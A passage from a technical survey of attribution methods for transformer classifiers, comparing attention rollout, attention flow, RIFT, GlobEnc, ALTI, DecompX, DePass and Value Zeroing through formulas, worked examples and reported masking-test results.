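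In the last layer, "good" gets three times as much attention as "not". All three methods also rank "good" higher, but they reduce the ratio to about 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. The scores don't show whether a word counted for or against the label. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the same point about rollout in image classifiers, where the map is the same whichever class has the highest logit.

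### How well rollout and flow predict an encoder's behaviour

In Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment, flow's correlation with the blank-out effects reached about 0.7 by the third layer. Rollout was at 0.51 in that layer and did not reach flow's level until the fifth. In the last layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

In one example, the model made a wrong prediction for a fragment ending "in that the female". Both methods gave a high score to an earlier plural noun that isn't the subject of the missing verb. Replacing it with a singular noun reversed the prediction, which confirms that the noun mattered. But in a correctly classified fragment about "the article on" some "large systems", both methods also gave a high score to the distracting word "systems". A high score for the wrong noun therefore doesn't by itself show that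 the noun caused an error.

The results were much weaker for a larger sentiment classifier. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 sentences from SST-2, a collection of short film-review excerpts. The correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares rollout with interventions instead of gradients, hiding one token at a time from a fine-tuned BERT-base and recording the change in the predicted class's logit. Rollout's correlation with these changes was 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on the longer IMDB reviews.

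CP-LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the value vectors while holding the attention weights fixed, reached correlations of 0.52 on SST and 0.26 on IMDB, so a method can do well on this test. However, the test puts rollout at a disadvantage, because hiding a word that works against the predicted class has a negative effect and rollout can't give a negative score. The formula that You and colleagues print for rollout also leaves out the identity matrix, so they may not have tested quite the same method. Even so, with a correlation so close to zero, rollout is a poor basis for explaining why BERT labelled a review as it did.

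*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a test in which a server classifies an image using only the patches a sender selects and transmits. Patches chosen by rollout gave lower accuracy than patches chosen by last-layer attention, except when the sender transmitted only a small fraction of them. Combining the attention of selected layers worked better than either method, so adding more layers to the product doesn't automatically improve an explanation.

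### Adding gradients to the flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, keep the maximum-flow idea but change the capacities. One version uses plain attention (AF), another uses gradients (GF), and a third multiplies the two (AGF). The AGF capacity of a link is

$$u_{ij}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\left(0,\ \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}}\right)$$

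where $H$ is the number of heads and $y$ is the model's output score. A link now has capacity only if a slightly larger attention weight would raise that score. This ties the explanation to a class, which plain flow can't do, although it discards links that count against the class.

The gradients also restrict the trace to the final [CLS] vector, the only one BERT's classification head uses. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht connect their network to the final vectors of all tokens, but the last-layer links to the other vectors have a gradient of zero and drop out. In the AF version these links remain, so the flow includes information that never reaches the head. AF also lacks the residual term, so its results only approximate those of Abnar and Zuidema's method.

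Sending flow through all the tokens at once may give more than one best solution, a problem that separate calculations avoid. In the "not good" example, the three input tokens can together send a total of 1 to [CLS]. "Not" could send any amount from 0 to 0.5 of this, and the other tokens would send the rest. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that two equivalent ways of setting up the network gave different scores for every sentence they tried. They add a logarithmic penalty that keeps the flow on every link away from both zero and the link's capacity, which leaves only one best solution.

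They also prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, which divide a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible group. Metzger and colleagues had earlier found a flaw in a similar proof, which assumed that blocking one token never affects the flow through another. That assumption can fail because flow from two tokens may have to pass through the same low-capacity link further on. Both papers avoid this problem by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate scores, but Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that this definition makes the result almost automatic. The payoff also measures flow rather than a change in the class probability, so the proof is not evidence that the scores are faithful to the model.

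The masking tests are more informative. The table gives AOPC for text classifiers, where higher is better. Each score is averaged over masks that hide from 10% to 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow (AF) | With gradients (AGF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 |
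| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, while flow did better than it on four. AGF had the highest score of any method on every dataset but Yelp, where it still beat rollout and flow. Its lead was large only on IMDB. On Amazon, integrated gradients, a general-purpose method that does not use attention, scored 0.434.

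In the same experiments, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also recorded the classifier's F1 score after masking, which should fall as far as possible. AGF did less well on this measure and didn't produce the lowest F1 on any of the five datasets. On AG News it left F1 at 0.64, while rollout, the weakest method there by AOPC, lowered it to 0.61. The paper's illustration doesn't help decide between the measures. For "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", AGF highlights "cute" and "smart", while AF spreads its scores almost evenly. A person would expect the words AGF highlights, which makes its explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful.

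*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) replaces maximum flow with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links. Its version with attention and gradients scored slightly higher than AGF on Yelp, Amazon and AG News, lower on SST-2, and much lower on IMDB, at 0.380. Its tables don't include Generalized Attention Flow, but the two papers report identical figures for the baselines they share, so the comparison is reasonable. The results give no general reason to prefer either algorithm.

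### RIFT's test on language models

The strongest evidence for using a single path comes from decoders, the model family that includes GPT. *RIFT* tests three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Of its 576 held-out prompts, 448 are artificial lookup tasks. A prompt might list records such as "river: M" and ask for the letter paired with one of the words. The other 128 each ask a question about a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer is a single word from that paragraph.

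For each prompt, the experimenters chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice, with a different random substitute each time. They measured how much each replacement changed the model's preference for the original answer, then compared the rankings. They fixed the baselines and the criterion for success before computing any effects.

RIFT's average rank correlation with the effects was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the dataset, while no baseline exceeded 0.37. The effects are noisy, since two random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71, so RIFT came fairly close to predicting them as well as a single repeat of the experiment would. Attention flow ranked the tokens purely by position, earliest first, in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. Rollout also strongly favoured early tokens.

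RIFT succeeded mostly by finding a strong direct link rather than a path through several tokens. In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route from the token that held the answer made only one jump between tokens. The information stayed at its own position, moved directly to the output position in one layer, and stayed there. On the lookup tasks, a score that simply marked the relevant records would have reached 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT scored 0.68 against 0.61 for such a marker with one model, and 0.67 against 0.60 with the other.

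Copying a word from a paragraph also differs from judging a review. In the "not good" example, the meaning depends on the two words together, and the strongest route from "not" passes through "good". *RIFT*'s experiments provide little evidence of how well a single path captures such combinations.

### Why adding up paths favours early tokens in a decoder

The rule that stops a decoder's tokens from attending to later ones is called a causal mask. On its way to the output, information can therefore stay in place or move right, but it can never move left. *RIFT* counts the routes from a token at position $s$ to the output at position $t$ in a model with $L$ layers:

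$$N(s,t)=\binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

With four tokens and three layers, the first token has 10 routes to the last position, the second has 6, the third has 3 and the last has 1. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the last position has 28 routes to it, and a token 100 positions back has about $3\times10^{27}$.

The proof isolates the effect of this count by giving every link the same conductance $c$, so no token's content matters more than another's. Any difference in scores must then come from the graph's shape.

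- **Rollout.** Every path has the product $c^L$, so the score is $c^L N(s,t)$. It grows roughly as the distance to the output raised to the power $L-1$.
- **Attention flow.** Only $t-s+1$ of the links leaving the token lead to positions from which the output is still reachable, so the flow can't exceed $c(t-s+1)$. It reaches this limit by moving to each of those positions in the first layer, staying there, and moving to the output in the last layer. These routes share no links.
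- **RIFT.** Every path has $L$ links and a resistance of $L/c$, so every token scores $c/L$.

Real attention weights are not all equal, and each row must add up to 1, so a token with more choices has less weight for each. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the corresponding result for tokens that spread their attention evenly over everything they can reach. Without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position $x$ in the prompt, after $H$ layers, is

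$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, this influence is the same at every position. With two, a token a tenth of the way into the prompt has about 22 times the influence of one nine-tenths of the way in. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that a causal mask shifts each token's context towards the first token as depth increases. Abnar and Zuidema had warned of this bias and advised normalising the weights before applying their methods to decoders. Metzger and colleagues normalise the flow so that equal weights give equal scores at every position. *RIFT* tests only the uncorrected methods, so its results show only that those fail.

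### What changes in an encoder

BERT has no causal mask. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the mask as turning a fully connected graph into a directed one with a position bias, and without it every token can pass information to every other in each layer. A route from an input token to the final [CLS] vector can pass through any of the $N$ tokens after each of the first $L-1$ layers. The number of routes is therefore

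$$\underbrace{N\times N\times\cdots\times N}_{L-1\ \text{times}}=N^{L-1}$$

The number of routes from a token doesn't depend on its starting position. With four tokens and three layers, each token has 16 routes. In a 12-layer BERT with 128 tokens, each has about $1.5\times10^{23}$. If all links have conductance $c$, rollout gives every token $c^L N^{L-1}$, attention flow gives every token $cN$, and RIFT gives every token $c/L$. Because none of these values depends on position, the proof is no reason to distrust rollout or flow in an encoder. A trained encoder may still attend more to some positions or to separator tokens, but that preference comes from the model, not from how the method counts routes.

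Attention flow has a separate weakness in encoders, where it may give many tokens identical scores and leave a tool unable to rank them. A token can't send more to [CLS] than the last layer's links into [CLS] can carry, and the capacities of those links always add up to 1. This limit is the same for every token in an encoder, so many tokens may reach it if the earlier layers have enough capacity. In a decoder, the limit varies with position because a late token can't reach all of the links.

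The experiment by You and colleagues already includes much of what a proper encoder test requires. A fuller version should add attention flow and the strongest path, calculate all three scores from the same graph, and compare them with the absolute size of each effect. Replacing each token twice, as *RIFT* does, would show how much agreement is possible given the noise. The inputs should include misclassified examples, as well as negations and sentence pairs, where words act in combination.

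The result would also help to explain RIFT's success. *RIFT* suggests that its method works because adding up paths favours early positions and because content travels along a few strong routes. The first reason doesn't apply to an encoder, which has no causal mask. The second would become much more credible if the strongest path still predicted BERT's behaviour better than rollout and flow. If the strongest path lost its advantage, the decoder results would mainly reflect the causal mask.

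## Splitting the classification vector into token contributions: GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX

Rollout, attention flow and RIFT describe the link between two tokens with one number, but the model passes a vector between them, and one number can't record a vector's direction. Suppose that after the first layer the vector at "good" is (3, 3), of which "good" supplied (3, 0) and "not" supplied (0, 3). These parts have equal length, so a method that records only length attributes half the vector to each word. If the second layer's value matrix keeps only the second entry, [CLS] receives (0, 3) from this position, all of it from "not", but multiplying the numbers along the path would still attribute half of it to "good".

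GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX address this by splitting hidden states into vectors. They write the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ as a sum, with one part for each of the $N$ input tokens:

$$x_i^{(l)}=x_{i\leftarrow 1}^{(l)}+x_{i\leftarrow 2}^{(l)}+\dots+x_{i\leftarrow N}^{(l)}$$

Before the first layer, each token's vector has only one part, the token's own contribution. Multiplying each part by a matrix and adding the results gives the same answer as multiplying the whole vector. The attention softmax, layer normalisation and the activation function in the feed-forward network are nonlinear, so each needs a special rule. GlobEnc and ALTI split the vectors only within each layer, then reduce each part to a single number and combine the layers by rollout. DecompX carries the split vectors through the whole model.

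### From vector lengths to GlobEnc

The first step was to measure what one attention head passes on. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each token's value vector by the head's output matrix and by the attention weight, and used the length of the result as the token's contribution. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the length of the vector before weighting often offset the attention weight. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 for [SEP], compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also shortens the vectors of common words. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so a display of the weights would miss this effect.

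A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follow attention. Adding the residual is simple, since token $i$'s old vector joins its own part. Layer normalisation is harder, because the standard deviation in it depends on all the parts together. If we treat that standard deviation as a known constant, the rest of the operation is linear. For a vector $z=z_1+\dots+z_N$, each part becomes

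$$g(z_k)=\frac{z_k-m(z_k)}{s(z)}\odot\gamma$$

where $m(z_k)$ is the average of the part's entries, $s(z)$ is the standard deviation of the whole vector, and $\odot\,\gamma$ multiplies each entry by its learned scale. With these components included, attention turned out to change the hidden states less than earlier work had assumed, because the residual connection dominates.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the split to the end of the layer by adding the second residual connection and the second normalisation. It leaves out the feed-forward network's output because the network's activation function is nonlinear. GlobEnc measures each part by its length and multiplies the resulting matrices over the layers. It doesn't need to fix the residual connection's share at one half, as rollout does, because the lengths already include the actual residual.

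Modarressi and colleagues compared each version of the method with gradient×input, a score that multiplies a token's input vector by the gradient of the class score. On SST-2, ordinary rollout had an average rank correlation of −0.24 with this score. Rollout assigns a fixed half of the weight to the residual connection, and replacing that half with the measured share raised the correlation to 0.19. Using vector lengths with the real residual raised it to 0.73, and GlobEnc, which also includes both normalisations, reached 0.77. Adding only the first normalisation to the 0.73 version reduced the correlation to −0.21. The two normalisations have a few extreme learned weights, which tend to be opposite in the same positions. Modarressi and colleagues therefore suspect that their effects largely cancel, which would explain why including only one can be much worse than including neither.

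Agreement with gradient×input doesn't establish that GlobEnc is faithful, because gradient×input is itself an explanation. In the later DecompX paper's masking tests, GlobEnc and gradient×input had almost the same AOPC on SST-2, 0.307 and 0.310, well below the best methods. GlobEnc may mainly reproduce a mediocre explanation with less computation than tracing gradients through every layer.

### ALTI: distance instead of length

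A long vector can point away from the sum that it belongs to, in which case its length overstates its contribution. ALTI, the method that Ferrando and colleagues proposed in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, uses the distance between a part and the whole instead. If $y_i$ is the vector after the attention block and $t_{ij}$ is token $j$'s part of it, the contribution is

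$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-t_{ij}\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-t_{ik}\rVert_1\right)}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, suppose three tokens contribute the parts (3, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (3, 2). Measured by ordinary length, their shares are 57%, 25% and 18%. In the $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ norm, the total has size 5 and the parts lie at distances 1, 3 and 6 from it, so ALTI gives 67% to the first token, 33% to the second and nothing to the third, whose part points away from the total.

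Ferrando and colleagues tested the rankings by removing up to half of the tokens, highest-ranked first, and averaging the fall in the predicted class's probability. For BERT on SST-2, replacing length with distance more than doubled the average fall, from 0.134 to 0.300. Summing absolute values instead of squares, which reduces the influence of a few very large entries, raised it to 0.317. Integrated gradients, which average the gradients at steps between an uninformative input and the real one, reached 0.223, and GlobEnc reached 0.174.

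ALTI stops at the end of the attention block, so it leaves out the feed-forward network and the second normalisation. Adding that normalisation to ALTI had almost no effect, although GlobEnc gave very poor results without it. ALTI's distance measure may be less sensitive to the extreme entries that the two normalisations produce. ALTI also ignores the classification head, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. Its map is therefore the same for every class, and no score can be negative.

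### DecompX, component by component

DecompX doesn't convert the parts to numbers between layers. For each input token $k$, it sends that token's parts through the same operations as the full hidden states:

1. **Attention.** Each head moves the parts between positions with the attention weights that the model computed for the real input. If $W^h$ combines the value and output matrices of head $h$, the part of token $k$ at position $i$ becomes
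$$z_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}W^{h}$$
2. **Biases.** The model also adds a learned constant vector $b$, called a bias, which doesn't come from any token. DecompX divides it among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product of $b$ with each part:
$$\omega_k=\frac{|b\cdot z_{i\leftarrow k}|}{\sum_m |b\cdot z_{i\leftarrow m}|}$$
Token $k$ then gets $\omega_k b$.
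3. **Residual connection.** The old part $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is added to the new one.
4. **Layer normalisation.** Each part goes through the function $g$ above, with the standard deviation of the whole vector. The bias of the normalisation is divided as in step 2.
5. **Feed-forward network.** The two matrices act on each part separately. Between them, a straight line replaces the activation function, as described below.
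6. **Second residual connection and normalisation.** These work like the first ones.
7. **Classification head.** The parts of the final [CLS] vector go through the pooler layer and the class weights, with the same rules for biases and the activation function.

The activation function needs its own rule because it acts on the total input to a neuron, the sum of what all the tokens supply. Write this total as $\zeta=\zeta_1+\dots+\zeta_N$ and the activation function as $f$. DecompX draws a line from the origin to the point $(\zeta, f(\zeta))$ and multiplies every part by the line's slope:

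$$\theta=\frac{f(\zeta)}{\zeta},\qquad \theta\zeta_1+\theta\zeta_2+\dots+\theta\zeta_N=\theta\zeta=f(\zeta)$$

The line is different for every neuron, position and input. It equals the activation function at the neuron's actual pre-activation value and at the origin, but generally nowhere else.

For example, a neuron might receive 0.2 from [CLS], −1.0 from "not" and 1.8 from "good", including each token's share of the bias. The total input is 1.0. BERT's activation function, GELU, turns this into 0.841, so the slope (output divided by input) is 0.841. Multiplying each contribution by the slope gives 0.17 for [CLS], −0.84 for "not" and 1.51 for "good", which add up to the neuron's output of 0.84.

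Every step thus either preserves the sum or uses a multiplier that makes it come out right for this input. By the end of the head, each class $c$ has one number per token, and the numbers add up to the class's logit:

$$y_c=y_{c\leftarrow 1}+y_{c\leftarrow 2}+\dots+y_{c\leftarrow N}$$

Because these contributions have signs, an interface can colour words green if they raised the logit and red if they lowered it. It can also redraw the colours when the user selects another class. DecompX needs more computation than the model alone. With 128 tokens, it must keep 128 parts at each of 128 positions, or 16,384 vectors per layer, where the model needs 128.

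### The masking tests

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX in 2023 on BERT-base models fine-tuned for SST-2, QNLI, MNLI and HateXplain. In MNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In HateXplain, it classifies posts for hate speech. The table shows AOPC with the highest-ranked tokens masked, averaged over the different shares of tokens masked. The last three rows show versions of DecompX that each lack one component.

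| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient×input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
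| DecompX without feed-forward network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

The full method outperformed all the others on every task. In a second test, the experimenters kept the top tokens and masked the rest. With only the top 10% of tokens left, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.89% by 2.64 percentage points, compared with 7.34 points for the best of the other vector methods and 15.6 for the best gradient method. In a third test, they trained a new BERT on the top 20% of each SST-2 sentence. It reached 92.2% accuracy with DecompX's selection and 88.3% with ALTI's. This result is weaker evidence because DecompX selects words that favour the label the first model predicted, and the selection can pass that label on to the second model.

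Much of DecompX's lead on SST-2 comes from its signed scores. Masking the words with the largest positive contributions first removes support for the label and leaves the words that count against it. Accuracy with DecompX's ranking averaged 40.8%, worse than guessing on a two-class task, as we would expect if the remaining words favoured the wrong class. An unsigned method masks both words that support the label and words that count against it. None of the other methods in the table had signed scores, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced even the gradient scores to vector lengths.

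The ablations support the same conclusion. Without the head, DecompX must score words by the lengths of their parts of the final [CLS] vector, and its AOPC on SST-2 falls to 0.288, below every rival method. This version still leads only on MNLI. The ablation removes the class weights and the signs together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Ranking the words by the absolute size of their logit contributions would separate the two effects.

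The ablations also give mixed support for carrying vectors between layers. DecompX without the head and GlobEnc with the feed-forward network include the same components of each layer, but DecompX carries the vectors forward while GlobEnc uses rollout. DecompX scores 0.03 to 0.06 higher on MNLI, QNLI and HateXplain, which supports the clear benefit that Modarressi and colleagues describe, but GlobEnc scores higher on SST-2, 0.326 against 0.288. The opening example shows that rollout can lose information, but on these tasks the loss was modest compared with the effect of the head.

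The feed-forward network mattered on three tasks and made no difference to AOPC on QNLI. Leaving out the biases slightly improved AOPC on every task except QNLI. Modarressi and colleagues include them anyway because, without them, the contributions don't add up to the logit and separators such as [SEP] get too much weight.

### Words that mattered for another class

In one MNLI example, the model predicted entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. GlobEnc and ALTI both highlighted the words "or bolted". DecompX, which includes the classification head, gave these words little importance for entailment but considerable importance for contradiction. A method that stops at the [CLS] vector can show that the words contributed to it, but not which class they affected. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that no explanation is complete without the head.

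The argument holds in general, because even a large component of the [CLS] vector has no effect on a class's logit if it is orthogonal to that class's weights. The example is less conclusive, because the evidence that "or bolted" favoured contradiction is DecompX's own output. The paper doesn't report whether masking those words lowers the contradiction logit.

Signed scores for each class also predate DecompX. In *AttCAT* (2022), Qiang, Pan and colleagues multiplied each token's hidden state by the gradient of the class score and by attention weights, then summed the results over the layers. The sign of the total shows whether a token supports the class. These totals don't add up to the logit. DecompX's tests don't include AttCAT, so they don't show how much of DecompX's advantage a signed method that needs less computation would match.

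Even an exact contribution to the predicted class's logit can mislead, because the label depends on differences between logits. If "or bolted" contributed 0.5 to entailment and 1.5 to contradiction, a display for entailment would colour it green, although it brought the model closer to predicting contradiction. Subtracting the contradiction contribution from the entailment contribution corrects this, giving −1.0. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explain logit differences this way when comparing singular and plural verb forms. A user who asks why a review was labelled negative instead of positive also needs this difference.

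### What an exact sum leaves open

The contributions add up exactly to the logit, but many other sets of contributions would too. For example, adding 1 to the contribution of "not" and subtracting 1 from that of "good" leaves the sum unchanged. The sum places only one constraint on $N$ numbers, and the rest depends on conventions for handling the nonlinear components and the biases. Modarressi and colleagues say that other rules for the activation function and the biases are possible, and defend theirs as simple and effective.

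Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, made a different choice. Their method extends the idea to generative language models. It also holds the attention weights fixed and also produces an exact sum. But where DecompX multiplies every part by the same slope, DePass divides a neuron's output by a softmax over what each token supplied to its input. A third option is to use Shapley values, with the neuron's output as the payoff to be divided. For the neuron in the example above, the three rules give:

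| Token | Input to the neuron | Line through the origin (DecompX) | Softmax (DePass) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| not | −1.0 | −0.84 | 0.04 | −0.66 |
| good | 1.8 | 1.51 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The contribution of "not" is negative under two rules and positive under the third, which uses a softmax and so never gives a negative share. Later weights can reverse the sign of a neuron's output, so the final DePass scores can be negative, but the sign passed on by a single neuron depends on the rule. Hong and colleagues present the exact reconstruction of the hidden states as a guarantee of faithfulness, but all three rules reconstruct them exactly.

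The line through the origin also understates the effect of words that switch off a neuron. Suppose that "good" adds 5 to a neuron's input and "not" adds −8. The total is −3, which GELU turns into −0.004. The line's slope is then close to zero, so DecompX assigns "not" a contribution of about −0.01 and "good" 0.007. Without "not", the neuron would have produced about 5, so DecompX assigns almost no contribution to a word that greatly changed the output. If a classifier handles negation by switching off neurons that respond to praise, "not" could look unimportant in the display.

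The rule for biases affects the colours more than the ranking. In the MNLI example, the words ranked in the same order with and without biases, but the bias shares determined which words counted as positive or negative. The masking tests offer little support for the rule, since AOPC was slightly higher without it on three of the four tasks. The rule also takes absolute values, so a part that points against the bias gets the same share as one that points equally strongly along it. A word may therefore appear pale red only because of this rule, and not because it is evidence against the label.

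DecompX holds attention weights fixed, so it doesn't credit a word for the influence it has through its query or key, which help determine how much tokens attend to each other. In "not good", the word "not" might make [CLS] attend more to "good". DecompX credits "not" only with what it passes on through value vectors, and credits the effect of the extra attention entirely to "good". It also holds the standard deviation in layer normalisation fixed, so it doesn't credit words for their effect on that value.

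In experiments with related methods, the effect of ignoring queries and keys varied between models. Arras and colleagues compared two versions of a method that passes the logit backwards through the layers. One holds attention weights fixed, and the other also assigns credit through them to queries and keys. They counted a success when one of the two top-ranked tokens belonged to the subject of the verb that the model had to predict. Assigning credit to queries and keys raised the success rate from 69% to 78% in BERT-base and from 69% to 88% in Llama-3.2-1B, but lowered it from 74% to 71% in the smallest GPT-2 model. The researchers could not explain the difference between model families. The BERT result suggests that DecompX may miss something by ignoring queries and keys, although the study didn't test DecompX.

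Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, criticise this family of methods more broadly. They argue that when different propagation rules give different scores, one can't say what a score means or which rule is better. Their own method, UNPACK, also keeps the attention weights from the original run, but it sends credit back through queries, keys and values in equal thirds, which is another convention. On 300 sentences with GPT-2 small, they removed tokens in both orders and measured the gap between the two probability curves. The gap was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.049 for a method that follows only the values, and 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, whose scores are never negative and don't depend on which word the model predicted. The test hardly distinguishes UNPACK from Information Flow Routes, despite how different they are, so it gives little reason to choose one set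 of rules over another.

Chen and colleagues also found that a component's contribution can differ from its causal effect. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task under study, while the components that earlier interventions had shown to be necessary lost much of their credit when the task was absent. A contribution that is similar for every input can be part of the logit without explaining why a particular review got its label. Chen and colleagues did not test BERT, whose order of normalisation would need different treatment.

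Signed scores from two other reasonable methods differed substantially on a real task. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect dementia from transcripts, compared integrated gradients with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Both are designed to divide the difference between the model's output and a baseline output among the tokens. Of the 20 tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest, only 11 had the same sign under SHAP, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36.

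### Use since 2023

Researchers have since used these methods as standard tools. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) includes ALTI and DecompX, with and without the classification head, among its six ways of scoring words. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses GlobEnc and DecompX scores to shorten prompts for language models.

DePass can split any direction in a hidden state among the input tokens, as well as the final logit. Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect untruthful hidden states, then used DePass to find the input tokens that contributed most to that signal. They gave Llama-2-7b false information along with questions about facts, which reduced its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that judged each token by its own hidden state. DePass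 did better in most settings tested, but the earlier method did better for both Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions. Because this test changes the input and measures the output, it is evidence that the scores identify words that affect the output, regardless of the rule used to compute them.

On Llama-2-13b, masking the tokens DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradients, attention or rollout. That comparison didn't include DecompX's slope rule as a separate method. For a BERT classifier, a useful experiment would compute contributions under several rules and compare their signs with the change in the logit when each word is masked. It should also mask words in pairs because, as Modarressi and colleagues point out, removing either "great" or "amusing" from "The movie was great and amusing" may have little effect while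 the other remains.

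## Measuring the mixing inside one layer: Value Zeroing and layer-wise integrated gradients

DecompX and DePass divide a vector among the tokens by convention, and different conventions can give the same word opposite signs. Value Zeroing and layer-wise integrated gradients (LIG) instead change the vectors inside a layer and measure what happens. For a single layer, each method produces a table with one row for each token that the layer updates and one column for each token it can read. Value Zeroing fills in this table by removing one token's content at a time, while LIG moves the vectors gradually from a neutral starting point to their real values.

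### Removing one value vector

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced Value Zeroing in 2023. It measures how much token $i$ depends on token $j$ in one layer as follows:

1. Run the model normally and keep $\tilde x_i$, the vector of token $i$ after the layer.
2. Run the layer again on the same inputs, but set the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head. Keep the original attention weights.
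3. Complete the layer, with its residual connections, normalisations and feed-forward network, to get the altered vector $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$.
4. Compute the cosine distance between the two vectors:

$$C_{ij}=1-\frac{\tilde x_i^{\neg j}\cdot\tilde x_i}{\lVert\tilde x_i^{\neg j}\rVert\,\lVert\tilde x_i\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if zeroing token $j$'s value leaves the direction of the vector unchanged, and it grows as the vector turns. Zeroing only the value keeps the attention weights fixed. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change its query and key, and therefore the attention weights, so the score would mix two effects. However, the score doesn't measure a token's influence on the attention weights in that layer, a limitation that DecompX shares.

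Cosine distance can rank tokens differently from the measures in the previous section. For example, in a layer without normalisation or a feed-forward network, suppose [CLS] keeps (2, 0) from its old vector and receives (0, 1) from "not" and (1, 1) from "good", for a total of (3, 2). Without "not", the total would be (3, 1), at a cosine distance of 0.035 from the original. Without "good", it would be (2, 1), at a distance of 0.008, because "good" mostly changes the vector's length. ALTI would instead give "good" twice the contribution of "not". Cosine distance is still a reasonable choice for BERT, because each layer ends with a normalisation that removes most differences in length.

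For small changes, the distance grows with the square of the angle, so a token that turns the vector twice as far gets about four times the score. This exaggerates the differences between the tokens' shares in a row without changing their order, and rollout multiplies those shares across layers. The researchers repeated their main test with Euclidean distance and with rank correlation, and found the same pattern.

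The diagonal of the table shows only what a token reads from itself through attention. Zeroing a token's own value vector leaves its old vector in place, because that arrives through the residual connection. The paper argues that the old vector already contains context from earlier layers, so treating it all as the token's own would understate the mixing.

### Tests on grammatical agreement

Grammatical agreement is useful for testing because we know which word should determine the model's choice. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the experimenters hid "do" behind BERT's mask token, and the model had to choose between "do" and "does" based on the subject, "pictures". They took 4,276 examples from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of minimally different sentences, and used half for fine-tuning and half for testing. BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% after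 it.

They then measured how much of the mask token's score each method assigned to the deciding word. In every layer, Value Zeroing assigned it more than the other mixing measures did. The result also held for two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention did worse than random scores. A model that is right 99% of the time must use the deciding word somewhere, so this is evidence for Value Zeroing. It doesn't establish that the model uses the word in every layer where the score is high.

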